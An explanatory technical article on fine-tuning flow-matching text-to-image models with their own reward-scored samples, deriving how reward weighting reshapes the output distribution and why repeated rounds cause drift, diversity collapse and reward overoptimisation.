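# Training generative models on their own reward-scored samples, and the risk of overoptimisation

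## What does it mean to train a generator on its own scored samples?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sounds or text resembling the examples in its training data. The most familiar kind is the text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Developers first train such a model on a very large set of captioned images, a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tune it, adjusting it so that its pictures follow prompts more exactly or look better to people.

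One way to fine-tune an image model is to train it using only images it generates itself. The model generates a batch of images, a scoring program gives each one a number, and an update to the network's weights makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. The approach has spread quickly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on a single method of this kind. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies such training to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two widely used image models.

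### From noise to picture

Both of those models use flow matching, as do most current image and video generators. Such a model represents an image as a long list of numbers, and random noise as a list of the same length. In large models, the image's list is a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels. The network learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which the numbers should change at any point between noise and image.

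Training goes as follows. Take an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, and draw noise $\varepsilon$, each entry from a standard normal distribution. Pick a time $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and blend the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and at $t=0.3$ it is 70% image. As $t$ grows, the blend travels in a straight line from $x_0$ to $\varepsilon$ at the constant velocity $\varepsilon - x_0$. The network receives only $x_t$, $t$ and $c$, and its task is to predict that velocity. The conditional flow-matching loss measures how badly it does:

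$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon - x_0) \big\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's weights and $v_\theta$ is the velocity the network predicts. The notation $\|\cdot\|^2$ means the sum of squared differences over all entries, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of time, captioned image and noise.

There is something odd about this task, because many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, and the network has no way to tell which pair it was. Under a squared error the best it can do is to predict the average of all the velocities that pass through that point. That average is exactly what generation needs. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, a 2022 paper, introduced the conditional loss, and Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*,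 explain why it works: its gradient equals the gradient of the loss one would really like to use, which compares the network with the true velocity of the whole distribution and which nobody can compute in practice. (Their guide runs the clock the other way, with noise at $t=0$, which flips the sign of the target.)

To make a picture, the model starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and walks back to $t=0$ in small steps of length $\Delta$:

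$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default, because a single step would produce a blurred image. At $t=1$ the blend contains nothing of the image, so the best prediction is the noise minus the average of all images that fit the caption. A single step of length 1 would land on that average, which for giraffe photographs is a brownish smear. With small steps, a rough layout forms first, and each later prediction starts from a point that fewer images could have produced.

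The only randomness in this procedure is in the starting noise. A single number, the seed, determines that noise, so the same prompt and seed give the same picture. Different seeds should give different pictures, and it is worth checking whether they still do after fine-tuning.

### One prompt through the loop

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts like "a photo of four giraffes". Their set-up shows the four steps of the loop.

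1. **Generate.** The model makes 24 images for the prompt.
2. **Score.** An object detector counts the giraffes in each image. The reward is $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}| / N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. Four giraffes earn 1, three or five earn 0.75, and an empty savannah earns 0.
3. **Update.** A change to the weights makes the better images of the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.
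4. **Repeat.** The changed model makes new images, and the detector counts again.

In the third step, "better" means better than the rest of the group. Flow-GRPO computes an advantage for each image by subtracting the group's mean reward from the image's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four images, with four, three, three and two giraffes. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75, and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The images with three giraffes contribute nothing to the update because their reward equals the group's mean. If every image in the group has the right number, the prompt contributes nothing.

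There are several ways to carry out the update. The simplest in Liu and colleagues' comparison keeps the highest-scoring image of each group and trains on it with the ordinary flow-matching loss, using the generated image as $x_0$ in place of a photograph. Another multiplies each image's loss by a weight that grows with its reward, such as $\exp(\tau r)$, where the reward temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply the weight grows. Flow-GRPO itself adjusts the probability of each generation step.

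This loop can greatly improve the score a generator is trained on. After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the requested number of objects in 95% of test images for counting prompts, up from 50% before. Some of the improvement carried over to harder prompts. A model that Liu and colleagues trained only on two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts asking for five or six.

This is online training, because each round scores images from the current version of the model. Offline training uses a fixed set of samples, whether people collected them or an earlier model made them. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) makes the same distinction between learners that gather new experience as they change and learners that have only a dataset. In practice, the difference is a matter of degree. When Liu and colleagues ran online versions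 of rival methods, they updated the model that produced the samples only every 40 training steps.

### Where the score comes from

The giraffe counter is a rule-based reward from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The rule is simple arithmetic, but it relies on a neural network, Mask2Former, to detect the objects and give each detection a confidence score. For counting, GenEval ignores detections scored below 0.9, because the usual threshold of 0.3 let through too many doubtful ones. GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgments 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector could merge overlapping objects of the same type into one, and giraffes in a herd tend to overlap.

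A similar rule scores text rendering. For a prompt such as "a sign that says OPEN", software reads the text in the image and counts the single-character edits needed to correct it. The reward is 1 minus the number of edits per character of requested text, with a floor of 0. "OPNE" needs two edits for four requested characters, so it earns 0.5.

Rules of this kind exist for only a few properties. A broader option is to score text-image similarity, and the standard tool for this is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, and its training pushed the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way and those of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine of the angle between the vectors therefore serves as a score for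 how well a picture fits a prompt. This score is weak on prompts where a count matters. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval agreed with people on counting 22 percentage points more often than the CLIP-based score did.

Neither kind of score knows much about whether a picture is any good. For that, researchers train reward models on human choices. Annotators see two or more images for one prompt and say which they prefer, and a network learns to give each image a number $r$ such that the probability of people preferring image A to image B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only differences between scores mean anything here. Three such models recur throughout this field:

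- ImageReward, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, learned from 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts, which took two months to annotate. It picked the preferred image 65% of the time, against 55% for CLIP.
- PickScore, by Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, learned from 583,747 choices that 4,375 users made while generating pictures for themselves. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. Human experts managed 68.0% on the same task.
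- HPS, the Human Preference Score, is now in its third version, for which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million comparisons, with 9 to 19 annotators judging most of the pairs.

Those accuracies should be judged against how often people agree with each other. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed about 65% of the time, so ImageReward predicted one annotator's preferences roughly as well as another annotator would have. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports that a recent image model still uses the same mixture, with preference models for general quality and specialised rewards for typography and editing.

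The loop still depends on human data, because the reward model was trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgements. But no person judges the images the loop is now producing. The reward model can score a million new pictures without anyone looking at them, but it reflects only the judgements collected before annotation ended. Ma and colleagues object to earlier preference datasets on these grounds. The images in the second HPS dataset came from generators no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a reward model trained on them has to extrapolate when it scores the output of anything better.

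Researchers therefore distinguish between the proxy reward, which is the score that training raises, and the gold reward, which is the true measure of quality, or what people would want if asked carefully. Nobody can put the gold reward into a training loop, so experiments substitute a better judge, either a panel of people or a stronger model kept out of training. The gap between the two rewards is easy to find in the giraffe counter. *DynEval* (2026), a comparison of image-scoring methods, reports that GenEval's detector often misses plainly visible objects. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and accepted some, including one for the prompt "a photo of a backpack". Preference models have a different kind of gap. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured a prettier image over the one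 CLIP chose, sometimes at the expense of what the prompt requested.

### Distance from the starting point

A common precaution is to discourage the fine-tuned model from moving too far from a reference model, usually the pre-trained one. This requires a measure of the distance between the distributions of images that the two models produce.

The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Write $p$ for the fine-tuned model's distribution and $q$ for the reference model's. Then

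$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over images drawn from the fine-tuned model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each image is under that model than under the reference model. It is 0 when the two models are identical. On prompts that ask for one object beside or above another, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got 24% of images right before Flow-GRPO and 99% after. If images are sorted only into right and wrong, the divergence is $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.24) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.76)$, or about 1.36. The divergence between the full distributions must be at least that large, because sorting images into two groups cannot increase the divergence.

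The Wasserstein-2 distance instead measures how far the images themselves have to move. To compute it, we pair each image from one model with an image from the other so that the average squared difference is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average. If fine-tuning brightened every picture by the same slight amount and changed nothing else, the Wasserstein-2 distance would be small, equal to the size of the brightening, but the KL divergence could be enormous if the reference model almost never made pictures that bright. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein-2 distance because an exact KL divergence requires the probability of each finished image, which takes a lot of computation in a flow model. Either measure can be used in training as a penalty against the reward,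 weighted by $\beta$ for KL and $\alpha$ for Wasserstein-2.

### Drift, diversity collapse and overoptimisation

The terms for what can go wrong are used loosely in the literature. Fan and colleagues put "policy collapse" and "overoptimization" in the heading of a single result, and Liu and colleagues count lost variety as a form of reward hacking. It is more useful to distinguish these failures because they have different causes, and Liu and colleagues' experiments include a clear example of each.

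Drift is growing distance from the reference model, whether or not anything is wrong with the result. The run that took the model from 24% to 99% on position prompts used a KL penalty, but the model still drifted. Some drift was unavoidable, because a model that places objects correctly has a different distribution from one that usually does not. The model's score on DeQA, an automatic judge of distortion and texture damage, barely changed, going from 4.07 to 4.01.

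Diversity collapse means that different seeds give nearly the same image. Liu and colleagues observed it when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty. Outputs converged on one style and varied little between seeds, while the DeQA score rose slightly to 4.16. This can happen even with a flawless reward function, because it scores each image separately and doesn't measure variety across images. If one image scores highest for each prompt, a model gets the highest average score by producing that image every time.

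Overoptimisation requires a flawed reward, because it means that the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls. When Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward without the KL penalty, the model reached the same 95% as the penalised run, but its DeQA score fell to 2.77 and its ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. The object detector behind the reward checked only that the objects were present, so ugly pictures could still score well. Both quality scores come from automatic judges used in place of people. Liu and colleagues measured them on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, so the damage extended well beyond pictures of countable objects.

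## How does weighting samples by reward change a flow model?

Multiplying each image's loss by a reward-based weight is the easiest update to analyse, because a short calculation gives the exact distribution of images that the updated model should produce. Fan and colleagues built their method, Online Reward-Weighted Conditional Flow Matching (ORW-CFM), on this calculation.

### The algorithm

ORW-CFM starts with a copy of the pre-trained model and repeats five steps.

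1. Draw a batch of finished images $x_0$ from the current model.
2. Compute each image's reward $r(x_0)$ and its weight $w(x_0) = \exp(\tau r(x_0))$.
3. Blend each image with fresh noise at a random time to get $x_t$, exactly as in pre-training.
4. Take one gradient step on the weighted loss below.
5. Return to step 1 with the changed model.

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\,w(x_0)\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon - x_0) \big\|^2\,\right]$$

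Apart from the factor $w(x_0)$ and the source of the images, this is the pre-training loss.

The four giraffe pictures from earlier have rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. At $\tau = 1$ their weights are 2.72, 2.12, 2.12 and 1.65, so the correct picture supplies 32% of the total weight and the worst one 19%. At $\tau = 10$ the correct picture supplies 85% and the worst less than 1%. The quantity $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ is a standard measure of how many equally weighted samples a batch is equivalent to. For these pictures it is 3.9 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.4 at $\tau = 10$. A steeper weight changes the model faster, but each update then depends on fewer images.

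Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. This suits preference models, because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. The scale of the reward does matter, and $\tau$ has to be set to match it. For Stable Diffusion 3, Fan and colleagues used raw CLIP scores with $\tau = 0.1$, so an image that scored five points higher than another got about 1.65 times the weight. They also tried dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, but this slowed learning when batches were small.

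### What the weighted loss teaches the network

Let $q$ be the distribution from which the images came. Theorem 1 in Fan and colleagues' paper states that a network that fully minimises the weighted loss will generate images from a new distribution:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{w(x)\,q(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w(x)]$$

If one kind of image has twice the weight of another, it becomes twice as common relative to the other as it was before.

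The proof has two parts. First, fix a point $x_t$ and a time $t$, and write $u = \varepsilon - x_0$ for the target velocity. As in pre-training, the network must give one answer $v$ for every pair of image and noise behind this point. Its expected loss there is $\mathbb{E}[w\,\|v - u\|^2 \mid x_t]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$v^*(x_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,u \mid x_t\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid x_t\,]}$$

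With equal weights this is the plain average from pre-training. With unequal weights it is an average in which high-reward images count for more.

The second part shows that $v^*$ is the velocity field of $p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose the images had been drawn from $p_{\text{new}}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x_t$ came from the image $x_0$ would be proportional to $w(x_0)\,q(x_0)\,p(x_t \mid x_0)$, where the last factor is the probability of reaching $x_t$ from $x_0$ by adding noise. Averaging $u$ with those probabilities gives the fraction above. So a network learns the same velocities from weighted training on images from $q$ as from unweighted training on images from $p_{\text{new}}$, and following those velocities from noise produces samples from $p_{\text{new}}$.

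*Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov, 2026) states the result in terms of this fraction. Fan and colleagues give a shorter argument. Since $w(x)\,q(x) = Z\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$, the weighted loss over $q$ is the ordinary loss over $p_{\text{new}}$ multiplied by the constant $Z$, so the same model minimises both.

Suppose an image is a single number, the model produces $-1$ and $+1$ equally often, and the reward gives $+1$ three times the weight of $-1$. At $t = 0.5$, the point $x_t = 0$ could have come from $x_0 = +1$ with noise $-1$, which gives a velocity of $-2$, or from $x_0 = -1$ with noise $+1$, which gives a velocity of $+2$. The unweighted average velocity is 0, and the weighted average is $(3 \times (-2) + 1 \times 2)/4 = -1$. Generation subtracts the velocity at each step, so with weighting, a sample passing through this point moves towards $+1$. Over all starting noises,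 75% of samples end at $+1$.

In their first experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model that generates handwritten digits, using as the reward a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that the digit was odd. If half the digits are even at the start and the classifier is always certain, one full round at $\tau = 1$ should raise the share of even digits to $e/(e + e^{-1})$, or 88%. The proportions among 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 should stay the same. The experiment ran for many rounds, and the average reward quickly came close to its maximum of 1, which means that almost all the digits the model generated were even.

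One reason to use exponential weights is that this reward can be negative. Theorem 1 as stated uses weights proportional to the reward, so a negative reward would imply a negative probability. The proof works for any weights that are never negative and have a finite, positive average, so $\exp(\tau r)$ can be used instead.

There is a deeper reason too. Among all distributions $p$, the one proportional to $\exp(\tau r(x))\,q(x)$ maximises

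$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Exponential weighting is therefore the best trade-off between raising the average reward and staying close to $q$, as measured by KL divergence. Bobrin and colleagues also derive the best weights for other measures. For the Pearson divergence, which penalises the squared change in probability ratios, the best weight is zero below a cutoff and rises linearly with the reward above it. In ORW-CFM, $q$ is the latest version of the model, so each round is kept close to the previous one rather than to the pre-trained model.

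### One gradient step at a time

Theorem 1 assumes that the network minimises the loss completely before drawing new images. ORW-CFM takes a single gradient step before sampling again, so it moves only a little way towards $p_{\text{new}}$ before starting from a new $q$.

The direction of that small move has a simple form. For small $\tau$, expanding the fraction above gives

$$v^*(x_t) \approx v(x_t) + \tau\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\,u \mid x_t)$$

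where $v$ is the current velocity and the covariance measures how reward and target velocity vary together among the images that could lie behind $x_t$. If all those images score the same, nothing changes at that point. If the better ones lie in a particular direction, the velocity turns that way. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, use this relation between the old and new velocities as the basis of a separate training method. Its objective has lower variance than flow matching itself, and they used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

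The covariance also explains how a model can move away from bad images when every weight is positive. A bad image still pulls the velocity towards itself, but better images pull harder, so its share of the model's samples falls. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the advantage itself as the weight, so images below their group's average have negative weights. When the samples are fresh and $\tau$ is small, both weightings move the model in nearly the same direction on average, because subtracting a constant from all the weights affects only the noise in the gradient. But Theorem 1 no longer applies with negative weights, because a distribution cannot have negative probabilities. At a point where negative weights outweigh positive ones, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the velocity moves further from the target.

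### What the method can do without

Many reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the model assigns to each sample. For a flow model this is

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p(x_1) + \int_0^1 \mathrm{div}\,v(x_t, t)\,dt$$

where $x_1$ is the noise at the other end of the path through $x_0$. The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,v$, adds up how fast each entry's velocity changes as that entry changes. An exact calculation is too expensive for an image with very many entries. Random vectors give a cheaper estimate, but the computer must still trace the whole path and differentiate the network along it. The weighted loss avoids all of this because sampling already takes care of $q(x)$: common images turn up often and rare ones seldom, without anyone computing how common they are.

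ORW-CFM also does not need the gradient of the reward. Some rival methods differentiate the reward with respect to the pixels and pass the result back through the generator. This is impossible for the giraffe counter, because its output jumps from one whole number to the next. ORW-CFM only multiplies the loss by the reward, so any program that returns a number will do. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, the reward was the amount by which JPEG compression shrank the image file.

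The model generates its own training images, and the weights determine how much each one counts, so nobody has to collect good images or label which images are better. The drawback is computing time, since every training image requires a full run of the generator. On a single NVIDIA A10 graphics card, the digit experiments took four to eight hours, and the compression and text-matching experiments took two to three days.

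### Earlier uses of the same idea

The rule predates image generators and appeared as reward-weighted regression in a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. Their learner fits a new policy to all the actions it has tried, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Fan and colleagues write the update so that an action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\tau r)$, which is Theorem 1 with actions in place of images.

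Later methods differ in how much of the batch they keep. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models Using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee and colleagues kept all of it. They generated a fixed set of images, trained a reward model on people's ratings, and fine-tuned the generator, multiplying each image's loss by its predicted rating.

RAFT, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, is more selective. It generates several outputs for each prompt and trains only on the best one. This is also a form of weighting. If $F(x)$ is the fraction of the model's outputs that score below $x$, the best of $K$ outputs follows the distribution $K\,F(x)^{K-1}\,q(x)$, assuming no ties. With 24 outputs per prompt, an output of median quality has a weight of about three millionths, and the very best has a weight of 24. The weight depends only on rank, so an image that wins narrowly is treated the same as one that wins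 by a large margin.

ReST, which Gülçehre and colleagues published for language models in 2023, keeps all outputs that score above a threshold and weights them equally. It trains several times on one large batch, raising the threshold each time, before it generates a new batch. ReFT comes from a 2024 paper by Huguet and colleagues on flow models that generate protein backbones. Fan and colleagues group ReFT with the reward-weighted methods that work mainly from a given dataset, but for their comparisons they ran a version that trains on fresh samples.

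Filtering and weighting differ mainly in how they treat low-reward samples. A threshold gives these samples zero weight, so in theory a kind of image that falls below it disappears after one round, and reweighting in later rounds cannot bring it back. An exponential weight makes such images rarer but never removes them completely. In practice, the difference shrinks at high $\tau$, where a finite batch may contain none of the rare images.

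*Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) brings the idea back to control. It applies Fan and colleagues' theorem to recorded demonstrations of uneven quality, so that the learner imitates the better ones more. The method collects new samples when progress stalls.

### A critic for unfinished images

ORW-CFM gives an image the same weight at every time $t$. If a picture puts the banana on the wrong side of the apple, the low score applies equally to the early steps that set the layout and the late steps that drew the fruit well. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AC-Flow, a method intended to correct this with a critic, a small second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished image.

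The critic $V(x_t, t, c)$ learns by minimising its squared error against the reward that the finished image actually received. The weight then becomes

$$w = \exp\big(\tau\,(r(x_0) - V(x_t, t, c))\big)$$

Suppose an image scores 0.9 and $\tau = 1$. The weight is 1 at a time when the critic predicted a score of 0.9, and 1.65 at a time when it predicted 0.4. Training therefore puts more weight on the points from which the image scored higher than the critic predicted.

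The critic changes how much each point counts in training, but not what the network should ideally learn from the weighted loss. At a given point $x_t$, the critic's prediction is the same for every image that could lie behind it, so the factor $\exp(-\tau V)$ appears in both the numerator and denominator of $v^*$ and cancels. Without the critic, points that lead mostly to high-scoring images have large weights and dominate the gradient. The critic makes the weights more even, which can help a network with limited capacity that learns from noisy batches. It also changes the balance between the reward and AC-Flow's penalty for leaving the reference model, because that balance depends on the size of the weight at each point.

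When Fan and colleagues added a critic without any safeguards, the generator's loss reached about $10^{12}$ and the images became distorted. The exponential in the weight probably explains the size of the loss. If the raw CLIP score is about 29 and an untrained critic predicts 0, the weight at $\tau = 1$ is about $4 \times 10^{12}$. Rescaling the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1 reduced the loss to around 100. AC-Flow also computes advantages from the batch average for the first 500 steps, while the critic learns, and clips advantages to between −5 and 5. The clip should rarely matter once the critic is trained, since both the rescaled reward and a sensible prediction lie between 0 and 1.

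Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with CLIP as the reward and averaged the results over three runs. They measured diversity as the average distance between the CLIP vectors of images made for the same prompt. They did not use HPS v2 (the second version of the Human Preference Score) or ImageReward in training.

| Training method | CLIP score | Diversity | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
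| None | 29.37 | 4.77 | 27.67 | 0.13 |
| Critic, with penalty (AC-Flow) | 32.93 | 2.77 | 30.59 | 1.20 |
| Critic, no penalty | 30.43 | 2.49 | 27.65 | 0.91 |
| Group advantage, with penalty | 30.97 | 2.73 | 28.29 | 1.05 |
| Plain reward, with penalty | 30.56 | 2.54 | 27.78 | 1.03 |
| RAFT | 29.73 | 2.14 | 26.87 | 0.79 |
| ReFT | 29.95 | 2.24 | 27.23 | 0.92 |

The fairest comparison for the critic is with the group-advantage run, which had the same kind of penalty but no critic. Adding the critic raised the CLIP score by about two points and HPS v2 by 2.3 points, with almost the same diversity. Training took slightly longer (30.8 hours against 28.7) and used slightly more memory (42 GB against 40). The comparison with RAFT and ReFT is less informative, because those runs lacked both the penalty and the critic.

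The gains on HPS v2 and ImageReward suggest that AC-Flow did more than exploit quirks of CLIP, although both scores are automatic and no people rated the images. But AC-Flow's diversity score was 42% below the original model's, a large drop that Fan and colleagues describe as "slightly lower" diversity.

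## Why does repeating the loop reduce variety?

One round of reward weighting at a moderate temperature changes a model only a little. The next round starts from the changed model and applies the same weights again, so the effects multiply. After enough rounds, almost all of the model's images are of the kind that scores highest.

### The distribution after N rounds

Let $q$ be the distribution of images from the pre-trained model. Suppose that in every round the network fits the weighted loss perfectly before it generates new images. By Theorem 1, the distribution after one round is proportional to $w(x)\,q(x)$. The second round draws its images from that distribution and weights them by $w(x)$ again, which gives $w(x)^2 q(x)$. Each further round adds another factor of $w(x)$. Theorem 2 in Fan and colleagues' paper on ORW-CFM proves by induction that after $N$ rounds

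$$p_N(x) = \frac{w(x)^N\,q(x)}{Z_N}, \qquad Z_N = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[w(x)^N\right]$$

With exponential weights, $w(x)^N = \exp(N\tau r(x))$. Only the product of the number of rounds and the reward temperature matters, so ten rounds at $\tau = 1$ should give the same result as one round at $\tau = 10$.

Suppose a model answers the prompt "a lighthouse" with a pencil sketch 60% of the time, a watercolour 30% of the time and an oil painting 10% of the time. The rewards are 0 for sketches, 0.5 for watercolours and 1 for oil paintings, and $\tau = 1$. After one round the three shares are in the proportions $0.6$ to $0.3\,e^{0.5}$ to $0.1\,e$, or 0.60 to 0.49 to 0.27. Dividing by their sum gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The same calculation for more rounds gives this table:

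| Rounds | Sketches | Watercolours | Oil paintings | Average reward | Chance that two images differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Variety rises at first, because the best kind was rare and the early rounds even out the shares. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would conclude that the loop increases variety. Watercolours also gain share while their weight is above the average, then lose share once the average exceeds it. The ratio between the shares of any two kinds changes by a constant factor in every round. The factor for oil paintings against watercolours is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, which compounds to 148 over ten rounds.

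### Where the loop ends

Lemma 1 in the same paper describes the limit when a single image $x^*$ has the highest weight. For any other image $x$,

$$\frac{p_N(x)}{p_N(x^*)} = \left(\frac{w(x)}{w(x^*)}\right)^{N} \frac{q(x)}{q(x^*)}$$

The fraction in the large brackets is below 1, so its $N$th power shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. If there are finitely many possible images, the share of $x^*$ goes to 1, and the model produces the same image whatever the seed.

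This argument needs a repair for real images, whose entries vary continuously, because any one exact image then has probability zero. Fan and colleagues' proof replaces $Z_N$ with $w(x^*)^N q(x^*)$, which is a sound approximation only when $x^*$ has some probability of its own. A safer argument compares groups of images. Take two weights $a > b$, both below the maximum, and write $P_N$ for probability under the model after $N$ rounds. Then

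$$\frac{P_N(w < b)}{P_N(w > a)} \le \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{N} \frac{1}{P_0(w > a)}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero if the pre-trained model has any chance of producing an image with a weight above $a$. Since we can choose $a$ and $b$ as close to the maximum as we like, the probability concentrates on images with nearly the highest possible score. If only one image has the top score and everything unlike it scores clearly lower, the model's images converge to that image.

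The condition on $P_0$ matters because reweighting can't raise the probability of an image that starts at zero, however high its reward or however many rounds are run. A flow model gives nearly every image some tiny probability, so in practice what matters is whether an image ever turns up in a batch. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the loop to exploration and say that the model would have to visit almost every possible sample to optimise the weighted loss.

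The formula assumes a perfect fit, which no real run achieves. ORW-CFM takes one gradient step per round, so $N$ in the formula is not the number of gradient steps, and it may take many steps to equal one full round. Training still favours high rewards, but the formula no longer gives the exact shares. Errors also carry over, because each round trains on images produced by the imperfect network of the previous round.

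### A perfect reward does not prevent the loss

The derivation holds even if the reward is accurate. Suppose that 0, 0.5 and 1 are exactly the scores people would give the three kinds of lighthouse after careful thought. The loop then raises average quality from 0.25 to 0.99, as the developer intended, but someone who requests four lighthouses will almost always get four oil paintings.

How much variety survives depends on how finely the reward separates images. Images that tie for the top score keep their starting proportions relative to one another. The giraffe counter gives a reward of 1 to every image with four giraffes, so in theory the loop would keep the whole range of correct images, from close-ups to distant herds. A preference model gives almost every image a different score, so the loop eventually leaves only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. This takes many rounds when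 the scores are close. At $\tau = 1$, if two kinds of image start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.01, it takes about 460 rounds to reach a ratio of 99 to 1.

The digit experiment suggests that small gaps matter in practice. Fan and colleagues found that variety fell as they raised $\tau$, and they describe the result at $\tau = 10$ as a collapse to a single point. If the classifier had always been certain, the mixture of even digits would have survived. The likely cause is that the classifier was slightly more certain about some digits than others, and the factor $N\tau$ in the exponent magnified the differences.

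Fan and colleagues saw a milder loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3, which they trained on the prompt "a cat in the sky" with CLIP as the reward. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, ORW-CFM raised the CLIP score from 28.69 to 33.63, while the diversity score, again based on distances between CLIP vectors, fell from 4.78 to 3.47. They call the resulting images nearly identical, but the diversity score was still 73% of the original, far from the single point of Lemma 1. RAFT, which trains only on the best image of each group, lost much more variety, ending at 2.05, although its CLIP score rose only to 29.30. The loss of variety therefore depends on how a method selects images as well as on how much reward it gains.

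### Choosing favourites instead of computing weights

A loop can have the same effect even if no one computes a weight. Midjourney, an image-generation service, shows users four versions of each picture, and they pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains pictures picked this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on users' favourite outputs from the previous model.

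In their mathematical version, the model produces $K$ images $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and a user picks image $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

For $K = 2$ this is the logistic rule used to train preference models. The next model fits the distribution of the picked images perfectly. Its distribution is $p_{N+1}(x) = p_N(x)\,H_N(x)$, with

$$H_N(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}\right], \qquad w = e^{r}$$

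The factor $H_N(x)$ is $K$ times the probability that $x$ wins against $K-1$ random rivals $y_1, \dots, y_{K-1}$ from the same model. It is above 1 for images that win more often than one time in $K$. It cannot exceed $K$, so having few candidates limits how fast any image can spread. When $K$ is large, the average over the rivals varies little and $H_N(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)} / \mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r}]$, which is exponential weighting with $\tau = 1$. In the lighthouse example, one round raises the share of oil paintings from 10% to 13.5% if users choose between two images, 16% if they choose among four, and 20% if the number of candidates is unlimited.

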